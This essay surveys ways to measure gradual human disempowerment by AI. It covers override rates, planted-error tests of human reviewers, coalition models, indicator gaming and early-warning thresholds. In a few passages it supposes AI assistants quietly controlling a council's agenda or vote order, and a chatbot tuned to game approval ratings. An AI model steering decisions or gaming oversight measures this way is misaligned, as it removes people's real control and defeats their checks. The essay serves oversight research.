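In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own the machines, and if AI systems earn something, governments can tax it. In this scenario a few people hold most of the power, which Davidson considers a serious but different danger. He guesses that everyone losing power to properly aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

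Ownership hasn't always preserved influence, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful but still lost ground to entrepreneurs. Property rights are also only as secure as the state that enforces them. Some defenders of the argument add that owners can lose control of what they still formally own. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, for example, even though the King doesn't set the taxes. But the Crown lost that power openly, when Parliament won control of taxation through a civil war and a revolution.

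Davidson also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would keep competing until they lost control themselves, if truthful AI advisers were warning them. They might fail to agree on how to share the benefits of holding back, or some might accept several decades of wealth and power in return for handing over control later. Neither side has evidence about how such leaders would behave.

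Davidson also objects that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could give them more of what they want. A count of the decisions AI makes would show this as a loss. The objection applies to every metric in this section.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several versions of the argument assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence, and it questions that assumption. The assumption could well fail, because AI development needs chip factories, power stations and patient investors, and a society in serious trouble may not keep supplying them.

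Davidson thinks people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such problems would damage the means of correcting them, such as elections. Waiting is safe only if someone can detect the problems while those means still work.

Labour's share of GDP, the most quoted figure, can't distinguish Davidson's scenario from the original one because it falls in both. In Davidson's scenario, the income that workers lose goes to a small number of human owners, while in the original, a growing part of the economy serves no human purpose, whoever nominally owns it. To tell the scenarios apart, an observatory would need to track who owns assets and whether those owners can still decide how to use them.

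### Five proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues list metrics for the economy, culture and the state. Of the five discussed here, only those for culture and legislation have much data.

One proposed measure is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. No statistical agency appears to count it this way yet. Human participation in the economy is easier to measure. Consumer spending, for example, has been fairly stable at around 70% of US GDP.

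To produce a figure for AI, statisticians would have to decide which income to attribute to it. In the earlier example, an insurer replaces a $50,000 clerk with a $10,000 AI service. AI's contribution is $10,000 if statisticians count what the AI company receives, or $50,000 if they count all the income that used to go to the clerk. Under the narrower count, if competition cut the price of the service to $1,000, AI's measured share would drop by nine-tenths even though the service did the same work.

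No data seem to exist on the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. Counting who formally decides wouldn't help. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires every director to be a natural person, so the count would be zero however closely directors followed an AI's advice. Surveys of how many hours executives use AI don't help either, because an executive can ask an AI about a major decision, such as where to build a factory, in a minute. Board papers would be better evidence. Researchers could use them to record who first proposed the chosen option, which alternatives the board saw and whether the board changed anything, but companies keep these papers confidential.

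Any measure of unsupervised AI spending depends on what counts as AI and what counts as supervision. Trading algorithms have bought and sold shares for decades without a person approving each order, and if they were included, their trades would far exceed the purchases of newer AI agents. Banks and card companies could produce a more useful series if each agent had its own payment credentials. They could then publish how much agents spend and the limit above which a person has to approve a purchase. A rising limit would show that firms were giving agents more discretion, whereas total spending would also rise if more firms let agents make routine purchases such as office supplies.

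Music streaming already provides a partial measure of how much widely consumed culture is made by humans. On Deezer, which doesn't recommend fully AI-generated tracks, at least 97% of streams are still of music that people helped make.

Readers also need to see the total alongside a share. Kulveit and colleagues compare one possible future for human culture to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. Human music could likewise flourish while its share of listening collapsed.

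One proposed measure for politics is the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Researchers can measure complexity from published laws. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020), Katz, Coupette and colleagues found that federal legislation in the US and Germany had grown much larger and more complex over about 25 years, which they attributed mainly to the expansion of the welfare state. The indicator was therefore rising long before lawmakers had chatbots, for a reason that has little to do with people losing influence.

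AI also weakens the link between how complex a law is and how well people understand it. A tenant who can't follow a 90-page housing act may learn her rights by asking a chatbot. She then understands the law better than before, but she depends on the chatbot's answers being correct.

### More AI use can mean more human power

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, if AI writes all of a programmer's code, the share of code written by AI is 100% whether she has lost control of her software or is building alone what used to take a team.

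Both effects can occur in one person. Benjamin Boudreaux studies AI at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes using AI to build apps and simulations that had seemed out of reach, but worries about accepting whatever the model produces. As a precaution, Boudreaux sets out some ideas before asking the model anything.

The LessWrong post suggests adding interviews and people's own reports of feeling disempowered. These would help interpret adoption figures, but people can be content while they hand over their judgment. Conversations with Claude in which people did this received high approval ratings.

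Prediction is a more objective test. Before running her software on an unusual order, the programmer could write down how she expects it to respond. If she is right 95% of the time in January and 60% in December, she has less control over the software, even if it works perfectly. The post gives an extreme example in which an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, so the person can affect everything but can't bring about any particular outcome.

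### Planting errors

Many organisations plan to keep control of AI by having a person approve its decisions. RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how much authority the AI has. The override rate is the easiest to collect, but it is hard to interpret on its own.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations on benefit claims in a month and 20 are wrong. A careful official rejects those 20, while a colleague who reads none of the recommendations rejects 20 at random to look conscientious. Both have an override rate of 2%. The LessWrong post proposes sending reviewers examples that they ought to flag. If a supervisor secretly adds 50 wrong recommendations, the careful official will catch nearly all of them and the colleague about one.

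A falling override rate is ambiguous because it may mean that reviewers are deferring more to the AI or that the AI is making fewer errors. If the AI's error rate drops from 10% to 2%, a perfect reviewer's override rate also drops from 10% to 2%.

A high override rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. In a 2006 review of drug-safety alerts in hospital software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Those rates may reflect the quality of the alerts more than how well the clinicians were supervising the software.

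Radiologists have taken a test much like the one the post proposes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
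| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A lot | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This is strong evidence that a qualified person's approval doesn't guarantee independent judgment. But it was an experiment, and radiologists might be more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long shift. No government or company appears to regularly publish results from tests that plant errors in its everyday AI decisions.

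Airports have long tested screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so planting errors to test reviewers can work as a routine. The test needs a fairly large sample, because even with 50 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 40 has a measured rate of 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The planted errors should be about as rare and as subtle as real ones, because people miss more errors when they are rare. The supervisor also has to remove every planted error before it causes someone to lose their benefits.

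A commenter on the post points out that planted errors mainly catch the failures that testers expect. They can also miss problems in the organisation around the reviewer. An official may spot a mistake and say nothing for fear of liability, or report it to a manager who takes three months to act. To catch these problems, testers would have to follow each planted error until someone corrected the decision.

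### Counting votes

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if removing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

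A committee of five that decides by majority makes a simple example. Any three members can carry a vote, so it always has ten minimal coalitions. Their composition changes as AI systems take over seats:

| AI members | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-member committee where three votes win, two AI members need at least one human vote to pass a measure, and the three humans can still pass one on their own. Once a third AI replaces a human, the AIs can pass a measure without any human votes, and the two remaining humans need at least one AI's vote. The mean number of humans per possible trio would not show this change, because it falls by 0.6 each time an AI replaces a human, whether or not the majority shifts.

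Human influence also depends on the voting rule. If the committee needed four votes out of five, the three AIs couldn't pass anything without a human's vote, and the two humans together could block any proposal.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people lose control. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part, for example when the committee shrinks from five people to three, so that two can form a majority. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain votes, as in the table. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which options reach the people who vote.

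Counting seats leaves out how the members vote. Suppose the committee's two AIs run on the same model and always agree, while the three humans each vote at random, with even odds. The AIs lose only when all three humans oppose them, which happens one time in eight. The outcome therefore matches the AIs' vote 87.5% of the time and each human's vote 62.5% of the time, even though a majority always requires at least one human. Two AIs that represented different people and often disagreed would have much less influence.

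The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. RAND presents this as a target for monitoring, but it shows only that power is concentrated, not who holds it. A firm whose sole owner decides everything has reached this state, while a committee of five AIs that votes by majority has not, because it has ten minimal coalitions. An observatory would have to report who is in the coalitions as well as how many remain.

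### When AI chooses the options

Now suppose that people hold all five seats and an AI system draws up the options. All ten possible three-member majorities are entirely human, so the committee looks as safe as it could be.

Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people don't know about the options the AI has excluded. Suppose a town council has money for one project, and its AI assistant reduces 40 ideas to a shortlist of two, a car park and a bus shelter. All five councillors would have preferred a library, but they never see that proposal. They vote unanimously for the bus shelter, and the minutes record a human decision.

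The assistant may not even need to exclude anything. Suppose the councillors rank three projects like this:

| Councillors | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Library | Park | Clinic |
| 2 | Park | Clinic | Library |
| 1 | Clinic | Library | Park |

Suppose a council is choosing between a library, a park and a clinic. The library beats the park by 3–2, the park beats the clinic by 4–1, and the clinic beats the library by 3–2. If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the third, the project held back for the second vote always wins. For example, if the first vote is between the library and the park, the library wins and then loses to the clinic. An AI assistant that sets the order can therefore pick any of the three. This requires preferences that run in a circle and councillors who vote honestly, so it won't arise in every meeting, but when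 it does, nobody can detect it by counting votes.

The council could test for agenda control by having the assistant record every option it rejects and adding one of them, chosen at random, back to each shortlist. If councillors chose the restored option in a quarter of their votes, the shortlist would be affecting what the town builds. Human officials also write shortlists, so the council should run the same test on theirs before blaming AI.

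RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making in different settings. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. Compliance would be easy to check, but an institution could meet the minimums with an official who approves everything, so they would work better alongside planted errors that test whether officials catch mistakes.

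Perhaps the most practical further recommendation is that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital could plan its shifts without AI for one day each year and record how long it took and what went wrong. If the exercise became harder every year, staff would know that the hospital was losing its ability to go back to human planning, even if nobody wanted to stop using the AI.

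### Indices and dashboards

Academic researchers have proposed the AI Power Disparity Index, a composite indicator of how AI shifts power between groups such as technology companies and civil society. It would combine each group's resources, its means of influencing others, the range of behaviour it can affect and how likely it is to succeed. It deliberately excludes the power of AI systems themselves, so it is better suited to measuring the concentration of power that Davidson expects than to measuring a loss of influence by everyone.

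The index has no scores yet. Its designers have concentrated on the theoretical framework, the first of ten steps in a standard handbook on building such indices. They recommend that experts choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews. Data will be hard to find because the proposal builds on a definition of power as getting someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and no dataset records what people would otherwise have done. Experts can estimate this, but the index would then partly measure their opinions.

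*Tracking AI Influence*, a volunteer dashboard, brings together metrics and news about AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. This saves readers time, but the dashboard can't fill gaps in its sources, and apparently no public series covers corporate decisions or planted errors. Its introduction also presents AI's growing influence as the thing to monitor, so a visitor could easily take any rise in AI use as a sign of disempowerment. A note beside each metric giving other possible explanations for a rise would help.

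Some of the researchers behind the original argument are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, made up of questions precise enough for forecasters to answer. One of them, David Duvenaud, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that such questions are hard to write because they have to define what a group wants and whether it could get it. Duvenaud had suggested watching for a large fall in sexually transmitted diseases, which might mean that people had become isolated, but could also mean that medicine had improved or that people had found more fulfilling relationships online.

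Combining several measures into one score adds another difficulty, because someone has to decide how much each counts. Suppose an index rates people's economic and political influence in two countries from 0 to 1:

| | Economic | Political | Score with equal weights | Score if politics counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Country B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

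Country A ranks first under equal weights and second if politics counts double. Both rankings are valid, but they reflect different views about whether prosperity can make up for a weak vote, and more data wouldn't settle that disagreement.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a single scale for all of civilisation, from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence). It acknowledges that the assessment involves value judgments and leaves open how influence is distributed among people. A democracy and a dictatorship could both score close to 1 on such a scale, as long as people rather than machines made the decisions. If an index published its components and weights, people living under a dictatorship could at least work out their own score.

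## Early warning: which indicators could move in time

A measure of human influence could be accurate and still arrive too late. Labour's share of GDP might one day prove that workers have lost their economic weight, when they have little left to bargain with. An early-warning indicator has to pass five tests:

1. *Early.* It moves before the harm, or at least before most of it.
2. *Time to act.* The gap between the signal and the harm is longer than a response takes.
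3. *Specific.* It reacts to harmful change and not to harmless change.
4. *Hard to game.* People who would lose from an alarm can't easily prevent it.
5. *Comparable.* This year's reading means the same as last year's, even if AI models and products have changed.

Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, argue that a warning signal should come at least a year and a half to two years before a banking crisis, because statistics come out late, officials watch a trend for a while before acting on it, and international rules give banks a year to build up extra capital. A signal can also come too early. If it comes more than about five years ahead, politicians may face pressure to drop precautions, because booms are popular and nothing seems wrong yet. The signal should also be steady, since officials can't do much with an indicator that switches between danger and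 safety every few months.

Few indicators predict well both shortly before a crisis and years ahead. Drehmann and Juselius tested several on 27 economies that had 25 crises between them. The debt service ratio, the share of income spent on interest and repayments, was extremely accurate in the last year before a crisis but got steadily worse further ahead. The credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far lending has risen above its long-term trend, worked well even five years ahead. A government with only the debt service ratio would be almost certain that a crisis was coming but have too little time to make its banks safer.

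### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1,000 public agencies use AI to make decisions, and staff at 50 of them (5%) are losing control. An alarm goes off at 80% of those 50 agencies and stays silent at 90% of the others (its specificity).

| | In decline | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are right. Healthy agencies outnumber the others by 19 to one, so they produce most of the alarms even if their error rate is low.

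An alarm like this is still useful. It raises the estimated risk at an agency from 5% to 30%, while silence lowers it to about 1%. In the simple model that Drehmann and Juselius use, acting is worthwhile if

probability of harm × share of the harm that acting prevents × cost of the harm > cost of acting

After an alarm, a response that prevents half of the harm is worth up to 15% of the harm's cost, but without an alarm it is worth only about 0.6%. An inspector's visit would easily pass this test, though shutting down the AI system might not.

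The agencies could also run a second check on the 135 alarms. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would confirm 32 of the 40 real cases and nine or ten of the 95 false ones, so about 77% of confirmed alarms would be right. But the two checks together would miss 18 declining agencies instead of 10. Independent errors are also hard to achieve, because two indicators that use the same language model to grade conversations will tend to make the same mistakes.

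Adding indicators to a dashboard makes a false alarm more likely. If nine independent indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a healthy year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 61%. An observatory should therefore decide in advance how many indicators must raise an alarm before anyone acts.

All of this assumes there are many similar cases from which to learn the error rates. There are thousands of hospitals and nearly two hundred countries, but only one world economy, and nobody knows how often civilisations lose control of their economies.

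### Forecasting democratic decline

Of the precedents for gradual disempowerment that have a forecasting record, the closest is probably democratic backsliding, the gradual erosion of democracy under elected governments. Each step can be small and legal, and the overall erosion is hard to undo. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) count 25 countries that have backslid since 1990. Only four have returned to their original quality of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has stayed there for more than five years.

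*V-Forecast*, from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, estimates each country's risk of dropping at least one step within two years on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. The researchers tested their models on 2010–2019, training them only on earlier years. Given one country that declined and one that didn't, the forecast ranked the first as riskier about 85% of the time. Averaging over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging a country, about 45% of flagged countries did decline, compared with 4% of countries picked at random.

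That is an impressive result for such a rare event, though more than half of the flags were wrong. The forecast also can't show whether a decline will come next month or in 23 months. It draws on more than 400 variables. V-Dem acknowledges that the models' complexity makes it hard to identify which variables drive a prediction, so a government can learn that a country is at risk without learning what to fix.

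An indicator's accuracy can also fade. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested a well-regarded 2010 model of political instability. The model predicted best in 1995–2004, the years its designers had used to validate it, and did relatively poorly afterwards. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time. The ways people use AI change much faster, so an indicator that passed a test in 2026 would need retesting within a year or two.

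Expert judgement has a mixed record. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, the political scientist Andrew Little checked forecasts of 69 bad events in American politics, such as deadly violence over an election result. Experts gave these events a 45% chance on average, but 22% happened. The experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than chance.

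Pooling the forecasts helped a great deal. Only one of the 40 events to which the median expert gave less than a 50% chance happened, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. Correcting the medians for pessimism cut the average squared error to 0.10, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Little appears to have derived the correction from the same events, so it will probably work less well on new ones. Still, a panel of experts on AI's effects could be useful even if its members are too pessimistic, as long as someone tracks how accurate their forecasts are.

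According to International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2025), the organisation's analysts review events in 173 countries every month and mark some as "to watch", meaning they are very likely to affect democracy within 12 months. Because each prediction is public and dated, anyone can later check whether it came true. The OECD's AI hazards have no deadline, so nobody can show that one was a false alarm.

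The most obvious indicators may not give the earliest warning. An analysis in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compared the 2013 scores of countries that had become less free by 2024 with those of countries that hadn't. Among countries rated "free", low economic opportunity was the best predictor of later decline, and election scores were only a moderate one. Among "partly free" countries, election scores did not predict decline at all. The analysis selected the most predictive of five features after the outcomes were known, so the result needs testing on later declines. But it is a reason not to rely on elections alone to detect whether people are losing influence.

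Even the outcome these systems try to predict is in dispute. Some researchers suspect that democracy scores have declined recently partly because the experts who assign them have become gloomier. *Measuring backsliding with observables* tests this by training a model to reproduce the scores from easily observed features, using only the years before backsliding is thought to have begun. The model then scores later years by the old standard.

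### Disease in wastewater

Health agencies can check an early warning indicator much more often, because new waves of infection keep arriving. People infected with the COVID-19 virus shed it into the sewers whether or not they take a test, so levels in wastewater should rise before the official figures do.

SARS-CoV-2 levels in wastewater often change days before hospital admissions or reported cases do. *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater* (Schenk, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) studied 189 American treatment plants and found that wastewater led hospital admissions by 2 to 12 days, though in Nebraska it trailed them by about four days. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* found that wastewater levels peaked about five days before reported cases.

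Ohlson, Rehn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance*, found that wastewater levels did not consistently lead reported cases in Sweden in 2023 and 2024. Most of the Swedish plants took one sample a week, which makes a lead of a few days hard to see. Leading reported cases is also harder than leading hospital admissions, the test in the American study, because people usually test positive before they go to hospital.

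The lead time also varies by disease. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus* found that in one city, wastewater data led diagnoses by five days for COVID-19 and by nine or ten days for flu, but gave no lead for RSV, another common respiratory virus. Similarly, an indicator that gives early warning of job losses may give no warning of a decline in reliable news.

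Norway's pilot programme did better on timing, with a lead of one to two weeks when infections were rising. But according to *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway*, staff couldn't tell at the time whether a higher weekly reading reflected a real increase or random fluctuation. Waiting another week or two to be sure would have used up most of the lead.

The Swedish results also show how much the share of correct alarms depends on the base rate. At the national level, wastewater monitoring detected 72% of increases in cases and had a specificity of 84%, which is worse than the imaginary alarm for public agencies. Yet 68% of its alarms were correct, because cases were rising in roughly a third of the weeks studied. If cases had been rising in only 5% of weeks, just 19% of alarms would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

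A hospital can call in extra nurses within a few days, but retraining workers or rebuilding a newsroom takes years, so warnings of AI's effects need to come earlier. Virus levels in wastewater can rise before hospital admissions do because people are infected before they become seriously ill. There should be an equally good reason to expect an indicator of AI's effects to change early. Junior hiring is a candidate because firms can cut it before they dismiss anyone.

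### Slower recovery as a signal

Some researchers hope to detect an approaching collapse from a system's fluctuations alone, without understanding what causes the collapse. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, compare the system to a ball in a well. As the system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, the sides of the well become shallower, and the ball takes longer to roll back after a push.

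Suppose that a fraction φ of any shock remains a month later. If φ is 0.5, an eighth of the shock is left after three months. If φ is 0.9, about 73% is left. Each month then resembles the one before more closely, and the shocks pile up:

variance of the series = variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − φ²)

As the month-to-month correlation φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of the series rises about fourfold, from 1.3 to 5.3 times the variance of the shocks. An analyst who sees both rise may therefore suspect that the system is losing its ability to recover.

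Dakos and colleagues reviewed 20 years of studies and found that the signals had detected tipping points in most cases. That result may overstate how well the method works, because researchers tend to study systems they already know have tipped. They also note that the same signals can appear before smooth, undramatic changes.

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested whether slower recovery from disturbances could warn that a bee colony was going to collapse. In their models, colonies did recover more slowly before collapsing, but detecting this reliably took longer and more frequent measurements than beekeepers usually have. In real hives, the signals barely distinguished the colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature predicted collapse slightly better,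 though still not well.

A lack of signals doesn't show that a system is far from tipping either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) warns against that inference because, in a system with many interacting parts, an observer may be watching a part that doesn't slow down. Some collapses also happen without slowing. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* (2024) simulated two such cases, and none of the four signals it tested gave a reliable warning.

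Nobody has shown that human influence over society has a tipping point, and it could just as well decline steadily, so it would probably fail the first of the beehive questions. The theory also works best when conditions change slowly, but AI is changing quickly. The longest AI-specific series have at most a few dozen monthly readings.

A more promising way to use the idea is to time how long a system takes to recover from a known shock. Dakos and colleagues call this the most direct method, but say that nature seldom provides a clear shock. An organisation could create one by working without AI for one day each year. If a hospital needed two hours to plan its shifts by hand last year and five this year, it would have measured its slower recovery without any statistics.

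### Nine candidates

No candidate has yet predicted either of the two slow changes, so the ratings below are judgements. "Within a year" means someone could start a regular series in that time with existing methods.

| Indicator | Early | Time to act | Specific | Hard to game | Comparable | Who holds the data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' catch rate on planted errors | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Organisations that use AI for decisions | Within a year |
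| Ability to run a service without AI for a set period | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Hospitals, agencies, utilities | Within a year |
| Share of consequential decisions that no human can overrule | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair | Companies and public bodies | Idea |
| Entry-level hiring in highly task-exposed work | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Payroll firms, statistical agencies | Exists |
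| Share of state revenue from labour | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Good | Finance ministries | Exists |
| Original reporting funded per head | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Publishers | Within a year; counts of reporters exist |
| Reach-weighted share of synthetic content | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Platforms | Exists for one music service |
| Discernment | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Survey organisations | Within a year |
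| Rate of severe disempowerment potential | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | AI companies | One measurement; series within a year |

The rate at which reviewers catch planted errors looks like the strongest early indicator. Reviewers stop paying attention before bad decisions pile up, and a manager can respond within weeks by giving each reviewer fewer cases. If the planted errors stay equally difficult, a falling catch rate has few harmless explanations. Keeping the difficulty constant will be hard, because the planted errors have to become subtler as the AI's own mistakes do.

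Tests in which an organisation runs a service without AI are easier to compare over time, because measures such as patients treated and benefits paid mean the same thing whichever model it uses. But rebuilding lost skills could take years, so the organisation has to find the problem while it still employs people who remember the old methods. The tests can also exaggerate the danger, because an organisation can depend on a supplier without being controlled by it, as hospitals depend on power companies for electricity.

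The share of decisions that no human can overrule comes closest to what people mean by losing influence, but it is easy to fake. A bank could give one clerk a veto over 10,000 automated loan decisions an hour and report a share of zero.

Entry-level hiring already has a monthly series that moved before unemployment did, but interest rates and changes in education can move it too. The share of state revenue that comes from taxing labour has a similar problem, because a government can lower it by cutting payroll taxes and raising fuel duty without anyone losing influence. The share would also fall after wages do, so it gives no early warning about jobs. It might give early warning about politics if Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need, because the share would fall before those citizens' representation weakened.

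Newsroom budgets should also move early, since a newspaper can lay off its court reporter months before it misses a major story. A budget cut doesn't always mean less reporting, because fewer reporters with better tools may do as much. Publishers would also have to separate spending on original reporting from spending on rewriting other people's.

The share of synthetic content that people see is a weaker candidate. It counts a popular song and a forged letter in the same way, and the detectors used to measure it go out of date.

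Measuring discernment, or how well people tell true from false, would detect harm only after it had happened, so it isn't really an early warning. It still belongs in the system, because without a measure of the outcome, nobody could check whether the other indicators' warnings were correct.

If severe disempowerment potential rose, an AI company could respond by changing how its model behaves, faster than a government could respond to any other indicator in the table. But the company also holds the data, runs the grading model and decides what to publish. Severe cases are also so rare that small grading errors can greatly affect the results. At the measured rate of 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, if a grader caught every severe case and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other conversations, more than half of its flags would be false positives.

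### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A reviewer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors can catch all of them by rejecting every recommendation. A hospital that knows when its day without AI will be can bring in retired staff. An AI company could train its chatbot to end each answer with "but it's your decision", which might improve its rating without making users any less likely to follow its advice.

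Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. The same applies to indicators that trigger a response. An indicator that leads only to a conversation with a manager will stay fairly accurate, but if it forces a bank to switch off a profitable system, people will often manipulate the figures.

Some practical steps can make these indicators harder to game. The organisation can publish the share of planted errors that reviewers catch together with the share of correct recommendations they wrongly reject, so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting everything. Outsiders can choose the planted errors and the date of the exercise. An auditor can grade a sample of conversations with a method that the AI company never sees during training, although keeping the method secret makes it harder for the public to check the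 auditor.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

A threshold agreed in advance specifies which reading counts as an alarm and what happens then. Without one, people will argue about each reading after they have seen it, and those who stand to lose from acting will find a reason to wait for the next one.

Suppose a benefits office plants 50 errors every quarter, and its reviewers normally catch 80% of them. The office agrees that if they catch fewer than 35 (70%) two quarters in a row, it will halve each reviewer's caseload until the rate recovers.

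| True catch rate | Chance of fewer than 35 in one quarter | In two given quarters running |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (normal) | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% (serious decline) | 90% | 82% |

Requiring two bad quarters almost eliminates false alarms and still detects most serious declines, but it delays the warning by three months. That delay is acceptable here because the office can cut caseloads quickly, but the same rule applied to annual data would delay the warning by a year.

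Bank regulators already do something similar. International rules use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital, though national authorities keep some discretion. Regulators could base the threshold on dozens of past crises. For most of the nine indicators, the early thresholds would be guesses, so the responses attached to them should require few resources and be easy to reverse.

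### Would anyone act?

Even so, a pessimist could argue that no indicator will persuade people in time. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* points out that better forecasts don't necessarily improve decisions, because policymakers often ignore them. Slow change also leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Somer and McCoy describe Türkiye's 2010 referendum on a package of 26 constitutional amendments. Most were uncontroversial democratic reforms, but several made it easier for the government to fill the courts with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy judged each amendment separately and voted yes, under the motto "Insufficient but Yes".

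In Venezuela, the opposition parties united behind a winning strategy in 2015, a decade and a half after democracy began to erode. People may lose the power to act before the evidence is good enough to convince nearly all of them.

Warning earlier also has drawbacks. Venezuela's opposition denounced the 2004 recall referendum as fraudulent, then struggled to get its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. In 2005 it boycotted the legislative elections, which helped Hugo Chávez's party gain complete control of the legislature. People who believe they have already lost control of AI might similarly stop trying to influence it.

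An indicator doesn't have to persuade everyone when it moves if an organisation has already agreed on a threshold and a response. People were persuaded earlier, before anyone knew whose budget the response would hit. A benefits office, for example, can then cut its reviewers' caseloads without first convincing the country that AI threatens democracy.

This reply works well for hospitals and government offices, which control both the measurement and the remedy, but less well for national trends. A parliament can repeal a threshold as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and a country that limits AI on its own may lose business to one that doesn't. Some indicators also have no agreed remedy. If the share of state revenue from labour fell by ten percentage points, for example, the obvious response, a state-paid income, could leave citizens even more dependent on the state.
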